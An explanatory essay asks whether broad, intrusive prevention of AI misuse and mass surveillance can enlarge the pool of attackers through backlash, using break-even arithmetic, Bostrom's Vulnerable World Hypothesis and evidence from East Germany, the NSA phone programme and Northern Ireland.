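# Can heavy-handed prevention of AI misuse create more attackers?

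## What the question is and how to count attackers

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to break into a hospital's computers or to work out how to grow a dangerous virus. Governments and AI companies try to prevent it with methods they know from older security problems. They limit who may use the most capable models, watch what users ask for, and ban, report or prosecute people whose requests look dangerous. People can get around these measures by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it outside the developer's control.

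Most complaints about such measures concern privacy, research or commerce. Another is that they may defeat their own purpose. A measure can make every attacker less likely to succeed and still create more attackers by angering people who had no plan to hurt anyone. The worry applies above all to heavy-handed prevention, meaning preventive measures that are broad, intrusive or punitive relative to the number of real attackers they reach. Defenders of strong measures reply that some extra anger is acceptable when a single successful attack could kill thousands, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has followed that reasoning as far as surveillance of whole populations. Both sides can accept that prevention makes some people angry, but they disagree about how many attacks a measure stops and how many attackers it adds.

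### Sympathisers, willing attackers and able ones

The pool of motivated attackers is everyone who, at a given time, is willing to attempt serious harm, whether or not they are able to. It excludes sympathisers, who approve of an attack or its cause and might cheer, donate or keep quiet, but would not carry out an attack themselves. It also excludes most people with the ability to do mass harm, among them many virologists and security engineers, because they have no wish to. An attack needs both will and ability, and AI matters because it could give the ability to people who until now had only the will.

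*Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) defines radicalisation as adopting extreme political, social or religious ideals, which need not include any willingness to attack. The definition of violent extremism it uses covers people who advocate or support ideological violence as well as people who engage in it. A finding that a policy increased extremism may therefore concern only opinions, and few people with radical opinions ever act violently.

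In *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) use a "stock of terror capacity" that includes money, weapons, know-how and a network of supporters, as well as recruits who will risk prison or death. This measure suits an organisation such as the IRA or Hamas, whose effectiveness, they argue, depends greatly on popular support. It suits a lone attacker with a capable AI model less well, because such a person may need little money and no network. For AI misuse, the number of willing people is the better starting point. Sympathisers still matter because they often decide whether anyone reports the attacker.

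### How prevention reduces attacks, or moves them

Deterrence means fewer attempts because people fear capture or punishment. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in a paper for the research company NSI (2024), ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, followed by its speed and then its severity. He concludes that deterrence can and often does work, but that its effects are typically weak. In one study of drug laws that he cites, differences in people's estimates of the risk explained about five per cent of the variance in behaviour. The effect may be weaker still for terrorists. Keohane and Zeckhauser doubt that threats of retaliation can contain them, since governments often cannot find them and some may welcome death.

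Denial reduces successful attacks by making the means of attack harder to get or use. A chatbot's refusal, an identity check before access to a strong model and a locked laboratory freezer are all forms of denial, and they work even on people whom threats would not deter. A good barrier can also reduce attempts, because an attacker who expects to fail may not try. Strategists call this "deterrence by denial", and *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) traces the term through two decades of writing on terrorism. Incapacitation reduces attempts because the authorities have jailed, killed or otherwise removed the attackers.

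A blocked attacker may also switch to another tool, target or place with no change in motive, which is called displacement. Sin distinguishes deterring terrorism as a tactic from deterring it as a strategy. A group that abandons hijacking because of airport searches has given up a tactic, but it leaves the pool of attackers only if it decides that violence no longer serves its goals.

Backlash occurs when a preventive measure increases the number or determination of attackers. Displaced attackers were already attackers before the measure, whereas backlash creates new ones or makes wavering people more determined. The two effects can look identical in a count of attacks.

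### Why punishment can produce defiance

In *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993), the criminologist Lawrence Sherman set out the best-known theory of backlash. He observed that legal punishment sometimes reduces later crime, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect, depending on the offender, the offence and the social setting. Sherman expected an increase when the offender considers the sanction unfair, has weak ties to the community or agency that imposes it, takes it as a rejection of himself more than of his act, and refuses to acknowledge the shame he feels. His shame then turns into anger and a proud refusal to submit. If he accepts the shame, the same sanction may deter him or make no difference.

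Sherman distinguishes "specific" defiance, in which the punished person offends again, from "general" defiance, in which a group reacts to the punishment of its members. General defiance matters more for the size of the pool, because news of one arrest can reach thousands of people who never met the person arrested. He also allows that deterrence and defiance can occur together and cancel out, so punishment may have made some people angrier even when a study finds no net effect.

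Tyler has argued since 1990 that people who mostly obey the law do so largely because they see the authority as legitimate, meaning they believe it has the right to be obeyed. In his account, legitimacy depends heavily on procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority decides and treats people. People judge this by whether they could put their side, whether the rules applied equally to everyone, and whether officials showed respect. An authority that loses legitimacy must rely on watching and punishing people, which costs more and fails wherever nobody is watching. If a company closes a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal, the researcher has grounds for complaint on all three counts, but having a complaint is very far from wanting to attack anyone.

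On both accounts, the breadth of a measure matters. Targeted measures are aimed at identified offenders, while indiscriminate ones apply to a whole group or the whole public. Most of the people affected by an indiscriminate measure have done nothing to deserve it, so they have good reason to think it unfair.

The criminologist John Braithwaite (2018) argues that defiance effects exceed deterrence effects for most values of the relevant variables. He treats deterrence as a weak strategy to try after somewhat less weak ones have failed. Tyler rates deterrence more highly but also considers it weak, and even a small backlash could outweigh a weak deterrent. Braithwaite's comparison is limited when applied to AI, because it sets defiance against fear of punishment. A barrier that physically stops an attack does not depend on fear, so a measure that includes one could still save lives overall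 even if its defiance effect exceeded its deterrence effect.

### The break-even arithmetic

To weigh these effects against each other, it helps to write the number of successful attacks in a year as a product:

successful attacks = pool × attempt rate × success rate

If one in ten people in an illustrative pool of 100 attempts an attack in a given year, and one attempt in five succeeds, there will be two successful attacks that year.

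Risk models for AI already use similar factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk in nine attack scenarios from the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack, and finds that all four contribute to the added risk from AI. Other models treat attackers' behaviour as fixed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes a constant number of attempts per year when it estimates how far safeguards lower the risk that novices synthesise a dangerous pathogen with an AI assistant's help. This simplification is reasonable for testing a filter, but it assumes there is no backlash, so the model cannot be used to test whether a safeguard provokes anyone.

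Suppose a measure cuts the attempt rate and the success rate, taken together, by a share d, and enlarges the pool by a share b. The new number of attacks equals the old number multiplied by (1 + b)(1 − d). Harm falls only if that multiplier is below 1, which happens when

b < d / (1 − d)

The right-hand side is the break-even backlash, the percentage growth in the pool that would cancel the measure's reduction in successful attacks. It rises quickly, as three illustrative values show.

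| Cut in attempts and successes together (d) | Break-even backlash | Size to which a pool of 100 must grow to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 125 |
| 50% | 100% | 200 |
| 90% | 900% | 1,000 |

Partial cuts compound, so a measure that lowers attempts by 30% and the success rate by 40% leaves 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of the original attacks, a 58% reduction. Its break-even backlash is about 138%, meaning the number of attackers would have to grow by that much to cancel the benefit. Backlash is therefore a serious objection to a measure that barely hinders attackers, but a weak one to a measure that stops nearly all of them, even if that measure is very unpopular.

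The formula counts all attackers equally, although some are more dangerous than others. People who join out of anger at a new rule may be less skilled or less committed than those already in the pool. If each newcomer is half as dangerous as an existing member, the break-even figure doubles. But if the measure makes existing members more determined, their attempt rate rises and d shrinks, which lowers the break-even figure.

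Displacement shrinks d too. Suppose, again for illustration, that a barrier halves attacks of one kind, but 60% of the blocked attacks reappear in another form. The net cut is then 20%, and the break-even backlash drops from 100% to 25%. The formula also gives every attack equal weight. If the newcomers favour small attacks while the barrier stops large ones, harm can fall even as the number of attacks rises.

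Barriers can also fail later. If a measure halves each attacker's chance of success but the pool of attackers grows by 80%, successful attacks fall to 90% of their original level. If the barrier then fails, perhaps because an open-weight model with the same abilities appears, successful attacks rise to 180% of the original level and stay there until the anger that enlarged the pool fades.

### Recruits and exits

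The break-even formula compares two moments, but people join and leave the pool all the time. They leave through arrest, death, age or a change of mind. In the long run the pool settles at the size where leavers equal joiners:

steady pool = yearly recruits / yearly exit rate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. With 10 recruits a year and an annual exit rate of 0.2, the pool of attackers settles at 50, because a fifth of 50 is 10. If a crackdown raises the exit rate to 0.3 but anger at the crackdown raises recruitment to 18 a year, the pool settles at 60. The crackdown removes a larger share of attackers each year but ends with more of them, because the exit rate rises by 50% and recruitment by 80%. The pool would shrink only if recruitment stayed below 15 a year.

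The pool takes time to reach its new level, so an early evaluation can mislead. If recruitment takes a year to respond, 15 people leave in the first year and only 10 join. The pool drops from 50 to 45, and the crackdown looks successful. Once recruitment rises to 18 a year, the pool grows again, passing 50 in the third year of the crackdown and continuing towards 60. The crackdown might still be worthwhile, because growth from 50 to 60 is a backlash of 20%, and cutting attempts and successes by more than a sixth would outweigh it.

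Keohane and Zeckhauser, who compare terror capacity to a stock of pollution, sort government defences into four kinds: reducing the stock, curbing the flow into it, averting particular attacks and limiting the damage. They suggest that tearing down the houses of terrorists' relatives might reduce the inflow of volunteers, whereas defiance theory predicts an increase. Their model cannot represent provocation, because government action in it can only reduce the growth of terror capacity.

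*Optimizing counter-terror operations* (Caulkins, Grass and colleagues, 2008) models two kinds of tactic, "fire", which provokes recruitment, and "water", which does not. *Optimal control of counter-terrorism tactics* (Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues, 2019) restates the equations, with drone killings and indiscriminate checkpoints as examples of fire and intelligence-led arrests as an example of water. In the restated equations, x is the size of the terrorist organisation, and x = 1 is the size it would reach if the government did nothing. With the standard parameters, a small amount of fire removes members in proportion to 0.1x and adds recruits in proportion to 0.05x^0.75.

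Removals exceed recruits at half the unhindered size (0.050 against about 0.030) but fall short of them at one per cent of that size (0.0010 against about 0.0016). The two are equal at x = 0.0625, and below that point the best policy in the model uses no fire. This is because a small organisation in the model draws more recruits per member than a large one, so a tactic that multiplies recruitment does proportionally more damage when few members are left to remove.

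The result seems to argue against heavy-handed prevention, since presumably few people would use AI for mass harm, but it calls for caution because the parameters are assumptions. The threshold also depends on the exponent of 0.75. With an exponent of 1, the ratio of removals to recruits would be the same at every size, and there would be no threshold. The model also has members recruiting new members, while a person who plans an attack alone with an AI model may recruit nobody.

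### Why the evidence is hard to read

Ideally, researchers would measure d and b for real policies and compare them, but two problems hinder this in nearly every study of the subject.

Governments crack down when violence is high or rising. Anyone who compares harsh periods with mild ones will therefore tend to find crackdowns and attacks together, even if every crackdown worked. This is reverse causation, because the violence led to the crackdown. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, document the pattern in the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, where suicide bombings that killed at least one Israeli led to a rise in Palestinian deaths. Timing can also make a crackdown look more effective than it was, since a government that acts at the peak of a wave of violence will often see a decline that would have come anyway. A convincing study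 needs a measure that was applied to some people, places or months and not others for reasons unrelated to how violent each already was. Random assignment would meet this condition, but few governments will assign crackdowns at random.

The other obstacle is that researchers can count attacks but not motives. If a measure doubles the pool of attackers and halves their success rate, the number of completed attacks is the same as if the measure had done nothing. Some researchers therefore try to estimate recruitment or intent indirectly. In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?*, Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues (2005) estimated recruitment by fitting a model of the stock of attackers to Israeli data. In their results, targeted killings of suspects were associated with enough new recruitment to raise the rate of bombings, while preventive arrests seemed to account for most of the decline.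 Jaeger and Paserman separated intended Palestinian violence from actual violence. Targeted killings of leaders reduced actual violence, but intended violence rose with the number of killings at low levels and fell at higher ones. A study of completed attacks alone would have missed the rise. Both studies' estimates of recruitment or intent depend on the accuracy of their models.

The most thorough early review of the evidence was *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that reviews research on social policy. It found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only 354 showed any sign of evaluating a counterterrorism measure. On closer reading, 80 seemed to do so. Of those, 21 tested, at least minimally, whether a measure was linked to an outcome, and 10 used a moderately rigorous method.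 The reviewers set aside three of the 10 that were medical papers, on subjects such as smallpox vaccination, which left seven.

Those seven studies contain 86 findings. Across the findings precise enough to combine, the weighted average effect was an increase of 0.30 attacks per period (a quarter of a year in most of the studies). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.98 to 1.59, so the average is indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers offer the average only as an illustration, since it mixes very different measures.

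Metal detectors and passenger screening at airports reduced hijackings by about 6.3 events per period. Other kinds of terrorism, including bombings and hostage-taking, rose by about 6.8, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. If attackers switched from hijacking to these other methods, as several of the original researchers suspected, the switch offset practically the whole reduction in events. A single 1978 study found that longer sentences for hijackers had no discernible effect, which fits Tyler's low ranking of severity.

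Military retaliation had worse results. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorist events rose by about 15 per period in the short run (with a wide interval, 3.5 to 27), with no discernible long-term change. Most of the increase was in threats, minor bombings and incidents without casualties. This looks like backlash, but the studies counted events, not people, so they cannot show whether new attackers joined or existing ones became more active for a while. The comparison also begins in an already violent period, since the raid followed a bombing in West Berlin.

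Lum and colleagues also had less independent evidence than the number of studies, seven, suggests. Five relied mainly on the same chronology of terrorist incidents, and the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler co-wrote three of them.

Research has grown since then, but the gap remains. Sydes and colleagues screened 63,763 records from 2002 to 2021 and found 70 eligible studies of what police, courts and prisons do about terrorism and radicalisation. Sixteen were randomised trials and 52 had what they call strong quasi-experimental designs, which include ordinary regression with control variables. Radziszewski and Kharmats (2024), in *Government Responses to Asymmetric Threats*, reviewed 192 empirical studies of counterterrorism published from 2010 to 2023 and defined "quasi-experimental" more narrowly. About 73% of their studies used qualitative methods, mostly case studies, and only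 one used a quasi-experimental method such as matching or a comparison of changes between affected and unaffected groups.

The studies' choice of outcomes is a larger problem for studying backlash. Of the 70 studies that Sydes and colleagues mapped, 20 measured terrorism in some form, and only five measured extremism or radicalisation, the closest available proxy for the number of potential attackers. One measured displacement. None evaluated an intervention on the internet, and none focused specifically on lone attackers.

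## Universal surveillance as a proposal and in practice

Nick Bostrom's argument for watching whole populations starts from the possibility that some future technology will let one person destroy a city or worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death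 of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes

In his main thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If the easy method had worked, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret.

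Suppose the US government then banned nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Universities would close departments and force out staff and students, who would speculate about the reason for what Bostrom calls "heavy-handed measures". Some would work it out, and a few of those would show off by telling colleagues. An opponent of the ban might publish the secret to prove the ban futile. None of these people would have to want to hurt anyone. The crackdown would spread the ability to attack without changing the will to attack, so it isn't strictly a backlash, but it would still lead to more successful attacks.

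The government then tries to remove the materials by confiscating glass and batteries, paying informers, raiding homes and executing offenders on the spot. In this scenario, which Bostrom calls the optimistic one, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen still destroy many cities.

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". They are the most dangerous of the motivated attackers. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He lists ideological hatred, extortion, mental illness and "revenge for perceived injustices" among their possible motives. The last is relevant here because governments can cause it.

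Bostrom considers four remedies. The world could restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals well enough that hardly anyone could commit a serious crime, or build global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He thinks a general halt to technology would be unrealistic and ruinous, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Against a weapon that any individual could use, he relies mainly on policing, with global governance to make reluctant states comply.

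Bostrom calls his picture of such policing the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, and its cameras and microphones stream continuously to a computer network. AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers may remove the tag only where other sensors cover the space, which includes most buildings. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He concludes that policing on something like this scale would be necessary in some scenarios, but not that anyone should build the system.

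### When one success is enough

Ordinary crime prevention can tolerate failures. Bostrom is concerned with threats where a single success may be intolerable, and he points out in a note that when many people can each act alone, the probability that somebody does so approaches one as their number grows. If N attackers each have an independent chance q of succeeding in a given year, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)^N, and so

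chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

Some illustrative values:

| Each attacker's chance of success (q) | 1,000 attackers | 2,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (no new prevention) | 63% | 86% |
| 0.0009 (a cut of 10%) | 59% | 83% |
| 0.0001 (a cut of 90%) | 10% | 18% |

Without new prevention, doubling the number of attackers raises the chance of a catastrophe from 63% to 86%. If prevention cuts q by 90%, the risk falls to 18% even when the measure doubles the pool. The case for a weak measure is much less secure. A 10% cut lowers the risk to 59% if nobody reacts, but a backlash of just 20%, giving 1,200 attackers, would raise it to 66%, which is worse than doing nothing. The result depends almost entirely on N × q, the expected number of successes, so the break-even backlash is the same as for ordinary attacks, about 11% for the weak measure and 900% for the strong one.

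The size of the pool changes the risk by the most percentage points when the expected number of successes is around one. With 10,000 attackers and a q of 0.001, a catastrophe is practically certain, and halving the pool still leaves a 99.3% chance. Cutting q by 90% lowers the risk to 63%, and cutting q by 99% lowers it to about 10%. When the danger is this high, neither moderate prevention nor moderate backlash would change the risk much, which helps to explain why Bostrom asks for "extremely effective" policing.

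Even a large cut in annual risk may only delay the harm. An annual risk of about 10% adds up to about 63% over ten years, the same as the risk in a single year without prevention.

Bostrom uses a related calculation to argue that changing motives would help little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from weapons available to individuals by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, so the number of users needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a very large number. If 1,000 people would use the technology, and the number needed lies between one and 1,000 with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the group to 500 still leaves a 90% chance that there are enough of them. If the range runs to a million and a million people are willing, halving the group leaves a 95% chance.

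By the same reasoning, backlash would do limited damage. If surveillance doubled the residual from 500 to 1,000, the risk would rise only from 90% to 100%. But Bostrom's estimate covers a wide range of unknown technologies, and in this illustration everyone who tries succeeds. For a known threat where most attackers fail, such as the one in the table, doubling the number of attackers does much more harm.

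### Whether policing everyone could worsen motives

Bostrom assesses improving motives and increasing policing as separate remedies, but policing could make motives worse. Universal monitoring is indiscriminate by design, so defiance theory predicts that it will anger people. Policing lowers q, but it also raises N if that anger turns people violent.

In one of his harsher examples, Bostrom supposes that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If those hundred prisoners and their families and friends produced just one new attacker, the policy would have replaced the one it removed. The policy might still delay attacks, and the innocent prisoners could not act while in jail, but their relatives could. Bostrom also mentions milder measures, such as keeping people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment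 or requiring only people on a list to wear tags.

Bostrom says little about this kind of risk. He writes that he will say "almost nothing" about the downsides of surveillance and global governance because they are well known, and that this does not mean the objections are weak. He does mention that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. In a note, he concedes that either remedy could in theory increase the world's total vulnerability. He suggests, for example, that global coordination might make effective national policing less likely, or the reverse, and that leaders with surveillance powers might make more foolish decisions. None of his examples involves surveillance driving ordinary people into the apocalyptic residual.

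The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes that objection directly in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), arguing that the residual is not a fixed group and that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of it. He fears a vicious circle in which growing surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which turns more people against civilisation and so seems to justify more surveillance. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The novel illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how often it occurs, and Ćirković gives no estimate. He proposes studying and reversing this radicalisation, which he thinks could at least buy time.

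Bostrom's argument supports only the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. A system limited to that purpose would give dissidents less to resent. But the tag would still record everyone all day, and people may resent the recording itself.

### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s, about 1% of the population were unofficial informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimated how this surveillance affected people after the state collapsed.

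The economists compared counties on either side of East Germany's district borders. The country's 15 districts had almost no political power of their own, but each district's Stasi office decided how to secure its territory, so the density of informers could jump at a border while laws and economic policy stayed the same. A simple comparison of heavily and lightly watched counties would mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already distrustful or rebellious. For each county, the economists also used the average density elsewhere in its district to separate the district office's general strategy from anything peculiar to the county.

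A rise of one standard deviation in informer density, more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. It also worsened reciprocity by 0.18, as people became more willing to return bad treatment. Monthly income fell by €84, and the share of time spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points. People in more heavily watched places were also less interested in politics and less inclined to vote. In the version published in 2021, Lichter and colleagues again report a lasting loss of trust in both other people and institutions.

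This design is much stronger than a comparison of whole countries. The estimates grew when the researchers tightened the design, and were larger at borders that cut through a single pre-war province, where both sides shared a cultural heritage. The effects on trust are modest, but they persisted after the Stasi was dissolved. Because the study compares places with more and fewer informers inside a dictatorship, it cannot show what light surveillance would do to a country that had none. Spying by friends may also damage trust between people more than automated monitoring would.

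The results on backlash are mixed. A greater readiness to retaliate is the study's closest evidence of a motive for violence, though it is very different from wanting to kill. Lower political participation suggests that people withdrew. This could still make policing harder if people who distrust officials are less willing to report a dangerous acquaintance, but the study did not test this.

### American telephone records

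For more than a decade the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records showed which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The agency began collecting them on the president's authority after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and from 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with approval from a secret court. Leaks by the contractor Edward Snowden exposed the programme in June 2013.

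In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the chairman of the independent agency that then investigated explained to Congress how a search worked. One of 22 officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion that a phone number was linked to terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and the contacts of that second group. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach over a million numbers.

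The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The Board, which had access to classified briefings and documents, knew of no instance in which the programme had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack.

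The government had offered twelve examples of the programme's success, presumably its best. In five, the records had only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In six more, the records repeated what the FBI had learned by other means or added minor detail. The remaining case was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was the only previously unknown terrorism suspect the programme had arguably helped to identify in seven years. He was not planning an attack, the FBI had already investigated him and closed the case, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

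Officials often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan who was already a surveillance target. The FBI identified the sender, Najibullah Zazi, and followed him from Colorado to New York, where he learned that the authorities were watching him. He later said this was why he and his associates abandoned the plan. The bulk records contributed one telephone number, which belonged to a conspirator the FBI already knew.

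The Board recommended closing the programme, but two of its five members disagreed. One of them, Rachel Brand, objected to shutting it down without an adequate alternative and thought her colleagues gave too little weight to the need to prevent attacks. Her concern has some force, since large plots are rare and seven years may be too short to judge a tool meant to catch them. But besides noting the lack of a dramatic success, the Board examined how investigators had used the records and found that the records mostly duplicated information available through narrower searches.

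A 2015 law replaced the programme with a more limited one, which still collected 434 million call records in 2018, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The new programme produced 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019 (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). Two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

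The telephone programme stopped almost no attacks, so its break-even backlash was close to zero. Its failure shows that collecting data on almost everyone need not reduce attackers' chances by much. It is an imperfect test of Bostrom's proposal, however, because call records show who talks to whom, whereas his tags would show what people do. Someone who builds a weapon alone would leave little trace in a telephone database but could hardly hide from a camera around his neck.

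The Board also expected the programme to have a chilling effect, meaning that people would give up lawful activities for fear of being watched. It argued that journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of controversial groups would have to communicate less, stop altogether or take burdensome steps to hide. The Board reached this prediction by reasoning and did not measure the effect. If it is right, surveillance could make attackers harder to spot, since innocent people would be hiding too. Bostrom likewise expects people under constant observation to become more guarded. The East German findings on voting and political interest fit the prediction, although they concern life after the informers had gone.

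In the East German study, Lichter and colleagues measured trust, political engagement and economic outcomes, and the Board measured the telephone programme's usefulness to investigators, but neither measured the number of attackers. The programme was also secret for most of the time it ran, so it could do little to deter attackers or anger bystanders. Its record before 2013 is therefore evidence only about detection.

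### Criticisms and replies

Some critics doubt that the danger justifies so much attention to surveillance. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say they make bad law. Bostrom partly anticipates this criticism. He does not assert that the hypothesis is true, and he says the reason to build surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. But that probability is hard to estimate without the kind of data Hanson asks for.

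Bostrom argues that there may be no time to wait for clearer evidence. A laboratory could publish a result and a blogger could explain how to misuse it within days, while a reliable monitoring system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use those powers.

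Bostrom expects wide public support for the Panopticon after attacks have ruined several cities. But he also argues for preparing early, which would mean governments building it before any such attack, when far fewer people would accept the need for it and more would see it as illegitimate. Any backlash would probably be greatest then, and Bostrom does not address this problem.

Another criticism is that different dangerous technologies need different defences. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, could reduce the harm from an engineered disease without anyone watching the public. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accused Bostrom of offering a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A reader replied that Bostrom claims only that surveillance would protect against a wide range of threats, and that he discusses its dangers himself. The essay's author agreed that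 Bostrom presents one reason in favour of surveillance, not a final verdict.

Ćirković would also put more effort into predicting which lines of research lead to black balls, so that societies can avoid them. But he defends Bostrom against the charge of promoting totalitarianism in general, which he associates with the scholars Hobson and Corry. As he reads Bostrom, the measures described grow more intrusive only in proportion to the threat, and an unlucky world might need the Panopticon.

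Bostrom recommends starting with much narrower steps than universal surveillance, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of key biological materials, and stricter identity checks on customers of biotechnology suppliers. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that private buyers would not need their own synthesis machines. Such controls protect against fewer threats, but they mainly affect people who seek access to dangerous tools and give most of the public no reason for resentment.

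## British counterterrorism in Northern Ireland, 1969 to 1992

The British government tried a series of harsh measures against the same opponents in Northern Ireland over two decades. Researchers have a much fuller record for Northern Ireland than for East Germany and the United States, where the studies of surveillance did not count attacks. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimates whether each of six measures made the next attack more or less likely.

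Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom when the rest of Ireland left in 1922. Most of its Protestants were unionists, who wanted to remain, and most of its Catholics were nationalists, who favoured a united Ireland. A unionist government at Stormont, near Belfast, ran the province for half a century, and Catholics faced discrimination in housing, jobs and local voting. Riots broke out in August 1969 after a civil rights campaign met violent opposition. The British government sent troops, whom many Catholics at first welcomed. The Provisional IRA, which formed that December, fought to defend Catholic districts and eventually to unite Ireland. Its supporters were known as republicans, and the militant unionists who opposed them were known as loyalists. More than 3,500 people died before the Good Friday Agreement ended the conflict in 1998.

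### Measuring the wait for the next attack

LaFree and his co-authors used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to see whether a treatment delays death. Here the event is an attack, and the hazard is the chance that the next attack comes today, given that it has not come yet. The model assumes that a government measure multiplies this chance by a fixed amount:

hazard with the measure = baseline hazard × hazard ratio

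A hazard ratio of 1 means the measure made no difference. A ratio of 1.5 means that on any day of the wait, the next attack is 50% more likely than it would have been without the measure. If attacks had been coming every ten days on average, at a steady risk, a ratio of 1.5 would shorten the average wait to just under seven days, and a ratio of 0.5 would lengthen it to twenty. The method's main advantage is that researchers do not have to know how the baseline risk changes with the time since the last attack. It also uses the date of every attack, so a reaction that lasts a few weeks is not hidden in a quarterly total.

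The results mostly pointed to backlash. The risk of new attacks rose after three of the measures and fell after one, and the other two had no clear effect.

### The six measures

The earliest measure the study examined was the Falls Curfew of July 1970. Soldiers looking for weapons sealed off a Catholic district of west Belfast for about a day and a half, confining people to roughly 3,000 homes, and four civilians died. The study found no clear effect on attacks. The Provisional IRA was seven months old, so any anger the curfew caused may have turned into violence too late for the estimate to detect.

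Internment, or detention without trial, began before dawn on 9 August 1971, when 3,000 troops raided homes across Northern Ireland. They arrested 342 people in the first 24 hours. Only 55 of them, about one in six, were IRA men, according to Williams (2022), in *Counterterrorism and just intelligence, an oxymoron?*. The authorities released 116 within two days but held about 100 others with no paramilitary involvement for longer. Soldiers broke down doors and took men away at night. Interrogators subjected 14 detainees to hooding, loud noise, forced standing, and deprivation of sleep, food and drink. All the early internees were Catholics, and the authorities interned no loyalists until February 1973. They had interned nearly 2,000 people by the time the policy ended in 1975. LaFree and colleagues associate internment with a higher risk of attacks.

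Operation Motorman followed in July 1972. Barricades had kept the police and army out of parts of Belfast and Derry, where the IRA operated freely. The army retook these "no-go areas" in a surge of over 30,000 troops, and the risk of new attacks fell significantly. LaFree and colleagues count this as their only support for deterrence, but some of the effect was probably denial, because IRA members who had lost the streets where they stored weapons and prepared bombs would have found attacks harder even if they did not fear the army.

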